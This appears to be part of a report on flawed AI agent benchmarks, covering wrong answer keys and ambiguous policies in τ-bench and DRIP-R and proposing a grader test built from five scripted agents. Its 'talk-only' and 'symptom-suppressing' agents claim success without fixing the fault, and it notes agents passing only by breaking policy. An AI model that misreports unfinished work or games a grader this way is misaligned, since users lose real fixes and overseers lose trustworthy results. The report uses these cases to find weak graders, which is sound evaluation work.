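The top agent on the leaderboard of Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* scores 58.4% on all 50 tasks. With the faulty tasks removed, the top agent scores 83.1% on the remaining 26. If the same agent leads both lists, it passed about a third of the faulty tasks. Where the answer key contradicts the policy, the agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

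### Policies with several defensible answers

Sometimes no answer key can be right because the policy is ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks with this problem. When Sierra revised the benchmark, it changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. A random choice of 29 tasks would include all seven only 1.6% of the time, so two separate reviews evidently found the same weaknesses.

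Sierra's corrections fix the expected outcomes for these tasks but leave the policy unsettled. Tasks 32 and 45 depend on the same clause, but the answer key now allows a workaround in one but not the other. The difference is in the customers' instructions, which the agent can't see, so the scoring is fair only if the customer says something that tells the agent which case it is handling.

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) designed a test around ambiguity. They took unclear passages from Amazon's return policy, such as the requirement that an item be "unused", and wrote 40 return requests that depend on them. They paired each request with ten customer personalities to create 400 scenarios. The possible outcomes include a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal.

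Four models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and in 13.3% they reached four different outcomes. Even when the same model handled a scenario twice, its outcomes matched between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. People who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain the models' disagreement.

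Borkakoty and colleagues replaced pass and fail with ratings by language models because there was no single correct outcome. The ratings covered matters such as how well the policy supports the decision. But these ratings are uncertain too. Two people rating the same conversation on a five-point scale chose the same score only 23% of the time, though they were within one point 72% of the time.

Rewriting the policy to remove ambiguity is the simpler remedy when a benchmark needs a clear verdict. When the researchers gave the agents a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the average rating for following the policy rose by 0.26 points. If the ambiguity has to stay, the criterion should accept every defensible outcome.

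### Five scripted agents on one telecom task

The following procedure is this report's own proposal. It adds two runs, a workaround and a different valid repair, to the tests by Chen and by Zhang and colleagues. These two runs matter especially for hidden faults. The example is the task by Barres and colleagues in which John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because it is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card.

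The agents and the customer are fixed scripts, so neither needs a language model. The customer does whatever the agent asks and believes every claim that the problem is solved, because a skeptical customer could hide a weakness in the criterion. Every agent except the idle one ends by claiming success.

The table shows the correct verdict for each agent and the verdicts that three possible criteria should produce. The task's actual criterion is the assertion that the phone's service is connected.

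| Scripted agent | Faults left | Correct verdict | Customer says it is solved | Service is connected | Phone matches the reference exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: ends the conversation at once | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Talk-only: says the phone is fixed | 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Symptom-suppressing: has John turn off airplane mode, connect to Wi-Fi and make calls through an app | 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
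| Reference: has John turn off airplane mode, then reseat the card | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Alternative: has John reseat the card first, then turn off airplane mode and switch on Wi-Fi as a backup | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

These verdicts are predictions based on the published task, and nobody has reported running the five agents. If the phone's code is correct, the task's own assertion should give the right verdict on all five. Relying on the customer's word would pass two agents that should fail, and the exact comparison would fail one that should pass.

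To run the test:

1. Write down the correct verdicts from the script and the policy before looking at the grader's code.
2. Run each agent on a fresh copy of the task.
3. Grade each run twice and confirm that neither the verdict nor the state of the phone and records changes.
4. Have a person examine every unexpected verdict, since the scripted agent may be at fault instead of the grader.
5. Repeat the test whenever somebody changes the tools, the customer's script or the grader.

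The symptom-suppressing agent needs a separate version for each plausible workaround and for each repair that an agent might leave out. The versions with omitted repairs add a check on incomplete repairs. The alternative agent also works better on tasks with two distinct remedies, such as extra data and a larger plan for a customer who would accept either.

Some tasks need different scripts. If the right outcome is a refusal, the idle agent should still fail, because it neither checked the facts nor answered the customer. This test alone would flag 23 airline tasks, by Zhang and colleagues' count. If the right outcome is a transfer, the talk-only agent should promise a transfer without calling the transfer tool.

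Most of the work can be automated for telecom. The task generator contains the faults and their repairs, so a program could write the idle, talk-only and reference agents for all 114 tasks. A person would have to devise the workarounds, but the tasks involve only three kinds of complaint. Running one version of each agent on every task would take 570 runs.

Developers should publish the results with the benchmark, including the tasks that fail. Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

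A task can get all five verdicts right and still miss side effects, such as a move to a more expensive plan. Testers can find these gaps by adding one unwanted change to a correct repair and checking that the task rejects the result.
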